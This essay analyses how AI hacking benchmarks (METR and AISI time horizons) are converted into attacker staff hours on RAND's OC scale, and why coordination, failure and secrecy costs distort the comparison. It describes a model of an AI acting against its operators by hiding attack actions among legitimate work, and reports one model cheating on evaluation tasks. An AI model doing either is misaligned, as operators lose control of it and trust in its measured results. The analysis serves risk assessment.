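# Do labor-hour estimates overstate what AI adds to cyberattackers? The costs of coordination, errors and secrecy

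## How is AI hacking performance converted into attacker staff hours?

A team of attackers can spend months breaking into a well-defended computer network. They have to study the target, find a weakness, write or buy tools, move from machine to machine and get the data out. AI systems now complete a growing share of such tasks in tests, so governments, AI companies and defenders want to know how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than the same attacker could without it. Security researchers call this increase uplift.

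Uplift is hard to observe because few attackers report how they work. One shortcut, called labor-hour equivalence, is to measure the AI system's work in hours of human labor. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of hacking tasks, give the same tasks to the AI system, and credit it with the human hours for the tasks it completes. Analysts then compare the credited hours with the staff hours of a known kind of attacker. For example, a lone hacker might have three weeks, or 120 hours, to spend on a target. If an AI system does tasks that would have taken skilled people another 4,680 hours, the total is 4,800 hours, as many as ten professionals work in three months. By this measure, the hacker is now at the level of a criminal gang.

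### The five attacker levels, in hours

RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, developed the scale of attackers for a study of how AI companies could protect their model weights (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities). Working with outside experts, RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity (OC) levels. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions unchanged. We, not RAND, calculated the last column below by multiplication, assuming an 8-hour day, a 40-hour week and a 160-hour month.

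| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Resources other than labor | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | none | 24 (three days) |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure, no prior access | 120 (three weeks) |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure, no prior access | 4,800 (three months) |
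| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | 192,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades | 3.84 million (two years) |

The hour totals depend on how "several" and "years" are read. Six months instead of three would double OC3 to 9,600 hours, and three years instead of two would raise OC5 to 5.76 million. A factor of two is small compared with the steps between levels, which are 40-fold from OC2 to OC3, 40-fold from OC3 to OC4, and 20-fold from OC4 to OC5. Each level also describes a single operation, not an organization, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

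The budgets are not proportional to the staff hours. Dividing one by the other gives about $208 an hour for OC3 and about $260 for OC5, but only $52 for OC4, which has to cover wages and everything else. RAND evidently did not calculate the levels from wages. Its study also notes that states develop tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than the whole effort from start to finish, which helps explain the low figure. The 192,000 hours of an OC4 operation therefore leave out years of earlier labor. An attacker who starts with AI agents and no infrastructure would have to redo some of that work or buy the results.

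The wording of the definitions is a bigger problem for the hour count. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size, so the team is a measure of capability. Two people with a thousand AI agents would be running an OC3 operation if they could do what ten professionals do in several months, however many hours the work took. An operation credited with 4,800 hours is not OC3 if it cannot do what those ten professionals could.

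OC3 also includes some attackers for whom labor hours are irrelevant. RAND places insiders there, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has far fewer resources than a gang but already has access to what the gang wants. At the top of the scale, resources other than labor matter more. When RAND's experts rated 38 ways of stealing model weights, they judged eight of them likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. More hours of work can't give an attacker legal cover or a tap on a telephone network. Hours are fair evidence of an attacker's level around OC2 and OC3, but weaker evidence above that.

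### How evaluators measure AI systems in hours

The hours on the AI side come from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

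p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. The horizon at 80% success comes from the same curve and is several times shorter.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing any particular two-hour task.

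A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often misread it as the time for which the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Horizons and payrolls are easy to confuse because both are stated in hours, but a payroll measures the total volume of work, while a horizon measures the length of the longest connected piece. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each take one. Its long tasks are hard to split, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next fault.

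METR also bases its human hours on testers it compares to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and it expects someone familiar with the work to be faster. A gang that has spent two months inside a company's network is no longer new to it, so an hour credited to an AI system may represent less than an hour of the gang's time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons specifically for hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses, for example by reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or by attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens,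 the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI deliberately chose a limit that lowers scores so that it can compare models over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

### A workload divided among agents

Two published conversions put these pieces together, and they use different kinds of hour. The older, a model from 2023, works with volume. It estimates how long AI agents would need to carry out an attack on the scale of those by advanced persistent threats, the state-linked groups behind the largest known intrusions. The formula is

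T = W / (N × V × F)

where *W* is the workload in skilled human hours, *N* the number of agents, *V* their speed relative to a person, and *F* the share of their actions that serve the attack.

The model uses 10,000 hours as a lower bound for *W*, based on two estimates. The first is for the SolarWinds intrusion of 2019 and 2020, in which a group linked to the Russian state put malicious code into updates of a widely used network product. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part. Their companies were among the victims, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, so the model assumes only 200 people working 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours. The second estimate is that assembling about a thousand relay servers around the world would take 10,000 hours or more, a figure that rests only on intuition.

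None of these figures is a measurement, and they don't fit well with RAND's scale. Ten thousand hours is about twice the OC3 level, but RAND puts many of the leading state-sponsored groups at OC4, with 19 times as many hours. Even the SolarWinds figure is only a third of an OC4 operation.

The model includes the term *F* because it deals with an AI system that acts against its own operators and has to hide the attack among legitimate work. *F* has the largest effect on the results. With 100 agents at five times human speed and one action in a hundred serving the attack (*F* = 0.01), 10,000 hours of work takes 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. With ten agents at the same speed and one action in a thousand, it takes about 23 years. One of the model's worked examples contains an error. For ten agents at ten times human speed and *F* = 0.01, it gives 100 hours, which would be right only if *F*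 were 1. The formula gives 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months.

A human attacker who directs AI agents has no such need to hide from the operator, so *F* is 1 and the formula sets no minimum attack time. At five times human speed, a hundred agents would finish in 20 hours and ten thousand would finish in 12 minutes. The SolarWinds attack took about 14 months from the first test code to detection, and part of that time was spent waiting for customers to install the poisoned update, which more agents would not have sped up. The model also assumes that agents have a human-like range of skills, and it includes no overhead for dividing the work or combining the results.

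### A horizon extrapolated to a working month

The newer conversion, from March 2026, works with length. Its subject is the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, an AI system that could plan and run a whole campaign against a well-defended network without human supervision. It sets OC3 as the minimum such a system must reach, and as a rough stand-in for that it takes a time horizon of one working month, about 192 hours, at 50% success. The date then depends on how many times the current horizon has to double:

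doublings = log₂(192 / current horizon)

The calculation has two starting points because the system would have to keep its own operation running as well as hack. Software engineering is the proxy for keeping the operation running. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's tasks. The target is 29 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take 34 months, until the last quarter of 2028. For hacking, the starting point is AISI's earlier estimate of 1 hour 20 minutes at 50% success, as of about mid-2025. The target is 144 times as long, or 7.2 doublings. At eight months per doubling, reaching it would take 57 months, until the second quarter of 2030.

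The forecast is presented as only a sketch, and it includes an alternative in which OC3 work requires a six-month horizon. That would add 2.6 doublings and push the range to between the second quarter of 2030 and the first quarter of 2032. The choice of target matters as much as any of the measurements, and the RAND definition does not settle it. An OC3 team puts in 4,800 hours, 25 times the 192-hour target. For the shorter target to be enough, the campaign would have to split into about 25 month-long pieces that separate agents could do and somebody could fit together. Some campaigns may divide that way, but in others the later work depends on earlier findings, and each of the ten people has 480 hours of connected experience by the end. The 192-hour target also allows for failure half the time, which a gang can tolerate on some steps but not on others.

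### What newer measurements do to the dates

The seven-month doubling time was already out of date when the forecast appeared. In January 2026 METR (2026) had released an enlarged task suite on which the horizon of models since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that quotes METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It also gives GPT-5.2 a lower horizon, 5.9 hours, after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

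AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking at eight months in November 2025, then lowered its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The bottom four rows of this table apply the March formula to the newer figures.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 192 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025, as published | 6 h 34 min | 7 months | 4.9 | late 2028 |
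| AISI hacking tasks, mid-2025, as published | 1 h 20 min | 8 months | 7.2 | spring 2030 |
| GPT-5.2, corrected | 5.9 h | 129 days | 5.0 | September 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h | 129 days | 4.0 | July 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 h | 129 days | 3.5 | mid-2027 |
| AISI hacking tasks, mid-2025 | 1 h 20 min | 4.7 months | 7.2 | spring 2028 |

The software date moves more than a year earlier and the hacking date two years earlier, mostly because of the faster pace. With the old seven-month doubling time, the software date would fall in the spring of 2028 even starting from the 17.4 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

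The hacking row combines a starting point at 50% success with a pace that AISI measured at 80% success. This mismatch is probably harmless, since AISI's November estimate of the pace was eight months at both levels. The pace used may well be too slow, because Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored far above the 4.7-month trend. AISI does not know whether these results mark a new trend or a one-time jump, and its test suite can't be used to settle the question. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

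METR's task suite has the same ceiling. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert counts only five tasks of that length among the suite's 228. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and that uncertainty alone puts the projected date for reaching 192 hours anywhere from November 2026 to November 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some of its tasks. In June 2026, METR reported three estimates of its horizon without endorsing any of them: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if the cheating runs are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success, which would put the model past the 192-hour mark already.

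Successive doublings in time horizon may not represent equal gains in AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through that easier range during the years METR used to estimate its 129-day doubling time, so some of the measured speed may reflect the range rather than the models' rate of improvement. An increase from 6 hours to 192 hours would be entirely outside that range.

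METR has since added longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth continues on some capabilities, but the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This affects the conversion into staff hours unevenly, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, while choosing which system to attack next, and when to leave one alone, looks more like the judgment tasks.

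The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the horizon at 80% success on real research work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to the messiness of real work. His data cover only five months and concern research, not hacking. But a campaign against a defended network is also messy, and if its horizon grows the way Naam describes, AI systems could finish a neatly packaged month-long task in mid-2027 but the OC3 campaign only at some unknown later time.

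## Which costs does the conversion leave out?

An OC3 gang's 4,800 hours are gross hours. They include all the time its ten members put in, including meetings, waiting for one another, redoing failed work, keeping members in line and covering their tracks. The hours credited to an AI system are closer to net hours, the hours that go into attack tasks that someone completes and uses. The AI system's hours come from separate, clearly specified tasks that it finished on its own. The conversion compares the two totals as if they were in the same unit.

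### How much of a gang's time goes into attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how an OC3 team that attacks small and medium-sized businesses spends its time. A completed attack takes about ten days of one person's work. Half of all attempts fail after a day, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter run the full ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days per attempt, which the model rounds up to five. Six of the ten members carry out attacks, while the other four build tools and infrastructure and modify malware. At five days per attempt, the six attackers could make six attempts a week. The model halves this to three, because a team of ten would struggle to manage six attempts a week and its members would sometimes have to wait for each other.

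Ten people supply 50 person-days in a five-day week. Three attempts at five person-days each use 15 of those, or 30%. If only the attempts that run to the end count, the figure is 7.5 person-days, or 15%. Adding the toolmakers' 20 person-days to that 7.5, since nobody can attack without tools, gives 27.5, or 55%. These inputs are assumed, and the spread from 15% to 55% comes entirely from the choice of what counts as attack work.

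*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports measured hours from a neighboring field, re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous search data. Testers spent 283 hours: 98 on strategy and planning, 153 on a line of attack that produced 93 hits, and 32 on another that produced none. The productive line took 1.6 hours per hit, but the whole project took 3.0 hours per hit. The testers worked openly and legally, so even the higher figure leaves out the work of maintaining secrecy and running a criminal gang.

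### What a benchmark hour contains

METR's time horizons leave out people's failed attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set the length of most longer tasks from 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They dropped the failures partly because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some testers lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. They acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half of the testers succeeded. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, people spent about 1.6 times the recorded time per success. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, also timed people only on correct attempts, 495 out of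 733. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5.

METR's method of averaging shortens the tasks further. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which is 2.5 hours, but an employer would pay for 11 hours, an average of 3.7 per person. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts model performance better. That is a good reason when hours measure difficulty, but not when they are used to estimate labor costs.

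Time spent learning the context has the opposite effect, because METR mostly includes it. METR excluded the time people spent reading the general instructions only on tasks of under a minute. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Testers also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had half forgotten, such as how to forward a network port.

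The effect is larger in a codebase that someone already knows. When outside contractors fixed problems in METR's software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so an AI system that made this repair would be credited with 81 minutes of labor for work an insider does in 5. This gap is far larger than the 1.6-fold effect of the dropped failures, though the evidence comes from a handful of repairs in one codebase. The gap also matters less at the start of a campaign, when a gang must learn its target too and its payroll covers that time.

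The human times for hacking tasks are less reliable. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) relied on "first blood" times from hacking competitions, which record how long the fastest group took to solve a puzzle. The group is often a team, and four people working for one hour use four staff hours. Peters agreed that this could be a large part of why his horizons, six minutes for the best models at the time, were so far below METR's. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he added that his human times had relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates and that all his longer tasks were competition puzzles, which cover only a narrow part of real attack work.

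A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take an expert about three hours. Its horizon on METR's software tasks is 12 hours, so anyone who applies that figure to a hacking campaign starts with a horizon four times as long as the one for hacking. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest hacking tasks, which matter most for estimates about campaigns.

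The table compares what the two totals include. The right-hand column describes METR's tasks that take more than a minute, and AISI's hacking tasks are similar in most respects.

| Cost | In a gang's staff hours? | In the hours credited to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | yes | no, only successful human attempts set the length |
| Learning the target | yes | mostly, at a newcomer's pace |
| Meetings, handovers and waiting | yes | no, no task involves other agents |
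| Damage from a single mistake | yes | rarely |
| Reacting to a changing environment | yes | rarely |
| Precautions against detection | yes | mostly no |
| Deciding what to attack | yes | no, the instructions set the goal |

### A correction factor

The two totals become comparable once each is multiplied by the share of its hours that turns into usable attack work. Let *a* be that share for AI-credited hours and *p* the share for the hours of a human team. An AI system credited with *C* hours then delivers *a* × *C* hours of usable work. A human team would need (*a* × *C*) / *p* staff hours to deliver the same amount. The equivalent in staff hours is therefore

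E = k × C, where k = a / p

We call k the correction factor, and it is our own illustration, not an established measure. The plain hour count overstates what AI adds when *a* is smaller than *p*, which puts k below 1, and understates it when *a* is larger and k is above 1. When the shares are equal, the plain count is right even if both sides waste most of their time.

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that people turn 40% of their hours into attack work. If an AI system turns 20% of its credited hours into attack work, k is 0.5, and 4,800 credited hours are worth 2,400 hours of a gang's time. If it turns 80% into attack work, k is 2, and the same 4,800 hours are worth 9,600. AI agents may waste a lot of work, but the count overstates their contribution only if they waste a larger share than people do.

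The shares for the gang and the AI system must use the same definition of attack work. In the OC3 time budget above, counting toolmaking as attack work raises *p* from 15% to 55%. Counting it for the gang but not for the AI system would cut k to about a quarter of its value, even though neither had become more or less capable.

The possible errors are also lopsided. Since *a* cannot exceed 100%, *k* cannot exceed 1/*p*, which is 2.5 when people use 40% of their hours. There is no similar limit in the other direction, and *k* falls to zero if none of the AI system's work is usable. But *k* corrects only for what happens to the hours after they are credited. If a test credits a system with too few hours because the system had poor tools or too small a computing budget, the error is in *C*.

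### Some abilities cannot be bought with hours

Meetings, rework, checking and routine precautions grow with the amount of work, so a factor such as k can represent them. Other requirements are closer to pass or fail. In the research behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants had eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The harder puzzles remained very difficult for novices and for technical users, including some with a background in security. With today's AI agents, people without security expertise can solve all the puzzles. The novices had lacked ability rather than time, so the hours a skilled person would have needed are a poor measure of how much the agents helped them.

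AI models can lack an ability in the same way. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US defense contractor Booz Allen tested models on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library. Nine leading models scored zero, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. If a campaign depends on exploiting a flaw like this one, the other models won't complete it, even if a labor-hour estimate credits them with a thousand hours for easier tasks.

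Hours are a weak guide to ability even among professionals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had security experts look for weaknesses in a real network. Each found between 3 and 13, and their active time did not correlate with their success. The study counted time as active only when people were typing, so it missed hours spent thinking or reading. Most weaknesses were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that the group benefited from members looking in different places. An hour count leaves out this benefit because it gives ten different people and ten copies of one model the same value.

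Staff hours also don't capture patience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the length of time an attacker can pursue a goal as a separate resource. A patient attacker can wait for favorable conditions and recover from failed attempts. The study cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that intruders stayed in a network undetected for a week or less in about 42% of intrusions, but for more than six months in about 12%. Someone who stays for six months may work only a few hours a week, and more agents would not shorten the wait, as in the SolarWinds attack.

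An estimate therefore justifies placing an attacker at OC3 only if the corrected hours are sufficient and the attacker has every ability the operation requires.

### The 25 tasks inside the OC3 target

The March 2026 forecast's 192-hour target covers only one of the 25 month-long tasks in an OC3 campaign of 4,800 hours. The count rises to 29 with the 167-hour month that Kwa and colleagues use, and to 30 if the campaign is counted as ten people working for three months. Kwa and colleagues chose a month, without reference to gangs, because new employees tend to finish their training in about that time. An AI system with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn a job as an employee does.

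Attackers can't fully plan in advance how to divide the campaign and join the results, because they can't assign anyone to take over a backup server until they discover that it exists. The plan has to change as the agents report back, and whoever updates it has to follow the whole campaign, so planning is a connected task that lasts the full three months. A person doing it needs the skills of a gang's leader, and the operation is then no longer fully autonomous. If an AI system does it instead, the system may need a longer horizon than the target.

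The target's 50% success rate adds to the work of joining. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance of all 25 succeeding on the first attempt is 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. With retries, 25 successes would take 50 attempts on average, if someone notices every failure and none does lasting harm. But GPT-5 consistently failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, which shows that failures are not independent. If that pattern held here, about eight of the 25 tasks would fail however often the agents tried, and the planner would have to find another way to do them.

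The target could also be too demanding. Kwa and colleagues used the same method to calculate time horizons for their human testers and for models. The testers were paid for up to eight hours on each task, yet their horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues call this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to quit. Even so, a person who works for a month does not necessarily have a one-month horizon. Members of a real gang might have horizons well short of 192 hours and still succeed, because they help each other, catch each other's mistakes and try again. A team of AI agents that could do the same might reach OC3 with a shorter horizon.

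### Who thinks the count is too high or too low

The March forecast includes the caveat that its task suites leave out long-term operational security (the precautions that keep an operation from being noticed or traced), coordination among many agents, and adapting a strategy while an opponent fights back. If a campaign needs all of these, when AI can carry it out depends on the skill that improves most slowly.

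Under the same forecast, fully capable agents would coordinate automatically and work at machine speed. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the forecast's researchers write that a single deployment might do the work of an entire organization, with many copies running in parallel. The two claims are compatible because the forecast defines such agents as systems that can already coordinate and evade detection. Tests that each model took alone don't justify assuming that today's models can work at that scale. The researchers work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants governments to pay for tracking these systems and defending against them. That request is easier to justify if the systems are powerful and arrive soon.

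Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that better models won't remove the delays that come from consulting people about an operation. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he expects AI to help with slow technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering, but to add little speed to network scanning, which is already fast. Decisions about the operation as a whole take time because the people who have to be consulted have different and often unstated goals. Handing more decisions to machines would shorten these delays, though perhaps not end them, and Lohn thinks the pace depends mostly on "brazenness and willingness to delegate."

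This argument applies more to states than to criminals. An intelligence agency that adds AI agents but keeps its approval process will have more finished work waiting for the same officials to approve, which lowers *a*. A lone criminal can let the agents decide everything and accept the risk. Lohn works at a policy research center, calls his assessments preliminary, and takes no position on whether AI will favor attackers or defenders overall.

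CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* is more skeptical about current attacks, arguing that people still direct AI systems and check their output, and that less skilled attackers often can't recognize the systems' mistakes. Its author is a former intern at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, and much of the evidence comes from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, which sell security products.

Booz Allen argues the opposite, that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk." For its main ranking, the company gave 18 models control of an attacking computer with no extra software to help them, and Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than initial access to the network. When Booz Allen connected a Claude Sonnet model to an attack harness, software that supplies tools, memory and feedback, the combination rivaled Claude Mythos, the strongest model in the ranking. The company gives no score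 for the combination, so the size of the gain is unclear, but a gain is plausible. AISI also says that its simple agent software and its token limit lower the scores of the models it tests.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It is a listed company that builds technology for US defense and national security agencies, and in its paper it urges the United States to speed up both offensive and defensive AI. But one of its own results goes against the conclusion. When defenders used coordinated measures such as deception against AI attackers, the attackers' success fell by more than 95%. Better harnesses would increase the hours credited to AI, but if such defenses work as well outside the company's tests, most of those hours would not produce usable attack work. AISI's simulated networks can't test this, because they have no active defenders and the model starts with access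 already gained.

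## What do human hacking teams spend on coordination and discipline?

Labor-hour estimates compare AI's contribution against a human team's payroll, so their accuracy depends on how much of that payroll goes to meetings, waiting and administration. Gangs don't publish records of how they spend their time, so the evidence comes from studies of software projects, one published time budget, and the leaked files of a criminal group that ran itself like a company.

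### Bigger teams get less out of each hour

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. When the project ran late, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. As he explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), new people take time to learn a project, and the colleagues who teach them have to stop their own work. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the ten people of an OC3 operation, 4,950 for the hundred of OC4 and 499,500 for the thousand of OC5.

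If every pair of teammates needed to talk for 15 minutes a week to stay informed, each member of a ten-person team would spend 2 hours 15 minutes talking to the other nine, or 6% of a 40-hour week. In a team of a hundred, each person would spend almost 25 hours, or 62% of the week. In a team of a thousand, each person would need almost 250 hours, more than the 168 hours in a full week.

Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification." Large organizations survive because they don't have everyone talk to everyone. A hundred people in a strict hierarchy have only 99 reporting lines, but the organization has to pay managers, and work is delayed while questions go up and decisions come down.

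Data from software projects suggest a milder penalty. Barry Boehm and colleagues fitted a cost model, COCOMO II, to 161 projects and published it in 2000. It has the form

person-months = A × size^E × M

where *size* is the amount of code, *A* is a constant and *M* adjusts for conditions such as the staff's ability. If *E* is above 1, effort grows faster than size. For a project with average ratings *E* is about 1.10, so ten times as much code takes 12.6 times as much work. With the worst ratings, which include poor teamwork, *E* is about 1.23 and ten times the code takes 17 times the work. With the best ratings *E* falls to 0.91, and larger projects become cheaper per line.

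COCOMO II covers software, not hacking, but its exponents give a rough sense of how much output per hour falls as an operation grows. An OC4 operation has 40 times the staff hours of an OC3 operation. With *E* at 1.10, it would get about 29 times as much done, or about 70% as much per hour. With *E* at 1.23, it would get only 20 times as much done, or half as much per hour. If an AI system could keep an OC3 team's productivity at any size, it could match OC4 with about 96,000 to 137,000 hours instead of 192,000. The correction factor for the same AI system could therefore be higher at OC4 than at OC3.

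### Half of the attackers' week

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk organization SaferAI, explicitly estimates the coordination loss for a team of ten. In the OC3 time budget, the researchers halve the number of attempts from six a week to three, because six seemed "somewhat implausible to handle" for a group that size. That leaves 15 of the 30 person-days available to the team's six attackers unused.

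The attackers therefore lose half of their time. The researchers chose this figure by judgment, without measurements. If the researchers had cut the number of attempts to four instead of three, the loss would have been ten person-days, and with five attempts it would have been five. Rounding also lowers the estimated loss. With the unrounded average of 4.25 person-days per attempt, the three attempts take less than 13 person-days and the loss exceeds 17.

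For the whole crew, the loss is 30% of the week's 50 person-days if the four support workers' 20 person-days count as attack work, and 70% if they count as overhead. AI systems get credit on hacking tests for writing exploits and reverse engineering, so the crew's toolmaking should count as attack work. AI systems rarely get credit for renting servers or renewing domain names, so the crew's time on those chores should count as overhead. The researchers don't split the 20 person-days between the two kinds of work.

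They checked the weekly figure against other evidence, but the results barely narrow down the coordination loss. Six attackers working five days a week, 52 weeks a year, have 1,560 person-days. The table compares that total with the time each estimate would require.

| Attempts a year | Where the number comes from | Person-days needed | Share of attackers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | low end of the range | 375 | 24% |
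| 150 | three attempts a week | 750 | 48% |
| 200 | final estimate | 1,000 | 64% |
| 350 | past successes of ransomware attackers | 1,750 | 112% |
| 400 | one paid ransom a month | 2,000 | 128% |
| 500 | high end of the range | 2,500 | 160% |

If the attackers make 200 attempts, as in the final estimate, they lose about a third of their time instead of half. Making 350 or more would take more time than they have, unless an average attempt takes less than five person-days or the support workers join in. The researchers say their capacity estimate "could easily be wrong by a factor of ~3."

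The estimate from past successes is also uncertain. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 2,500 victims in four years and 190 affiliates, the outside attackers who use its software, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers assume three to four successes per person per year and a 10% success rate, which gives 35 attempts per person per year and 350 for ten people. But elsewhere they define an affiliate as a whole crew, which would mean about 35 attempts for the crew, not 350. Two convicted LockBit affiliates, each with at least 12 attacks in two or three years, fit the per-person reading better. Because the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of ten, past successes can't be used to estimate how much time a crew loses.

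### Conti's payroll and managers

The leaked files of Conti, a ransomware gang of Russian origin that was active from 2020 to 2022, come closer to a measurement. Conti wrote software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can sell the victim the key, and it lent the software to affiliates for a share of the ransom. In February 2022 the Twitter account ContiLeaks published the gang's internal chats. According to the security company Trellix, Conti had about 100 people on its payroll, who worked from 10:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, five days a week, and got holidays and sick days. Krebs on Security (2022) adds that managers staggered the working weeks so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or negotiate with victims.

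RAND's description of an OC4 team is also a hundred people working for a year, but Conti spread its 192,000 hours a year over many attacks. *Conti Inc* (Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, 2023) cites a count of more than 700 campaigns. If the payroll held steady for two years, that is about 550 staff hours, or 69 person-days, per campaign. The SaferAI-led study allows ten person-days for a completed attack on a small or medium-sized business. The comparison is loose because Conti also attacked much larger targets and affiliates added their own hours. Still, the people who carry out a break-in seem to do a small part of the work behind it.

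An affiliate's own staff hours don't include all of that labor. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) traced 17 Conti ransom payments that were split directly between two wallets in fixed proportions. The gang's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. For that fee, affiliates get software that other people wrote and maintain, and sometimes help with negotiating or laundering the money, so a ten-person crew that rents its ransomware uses more labor than its own 4,800 staff hours.

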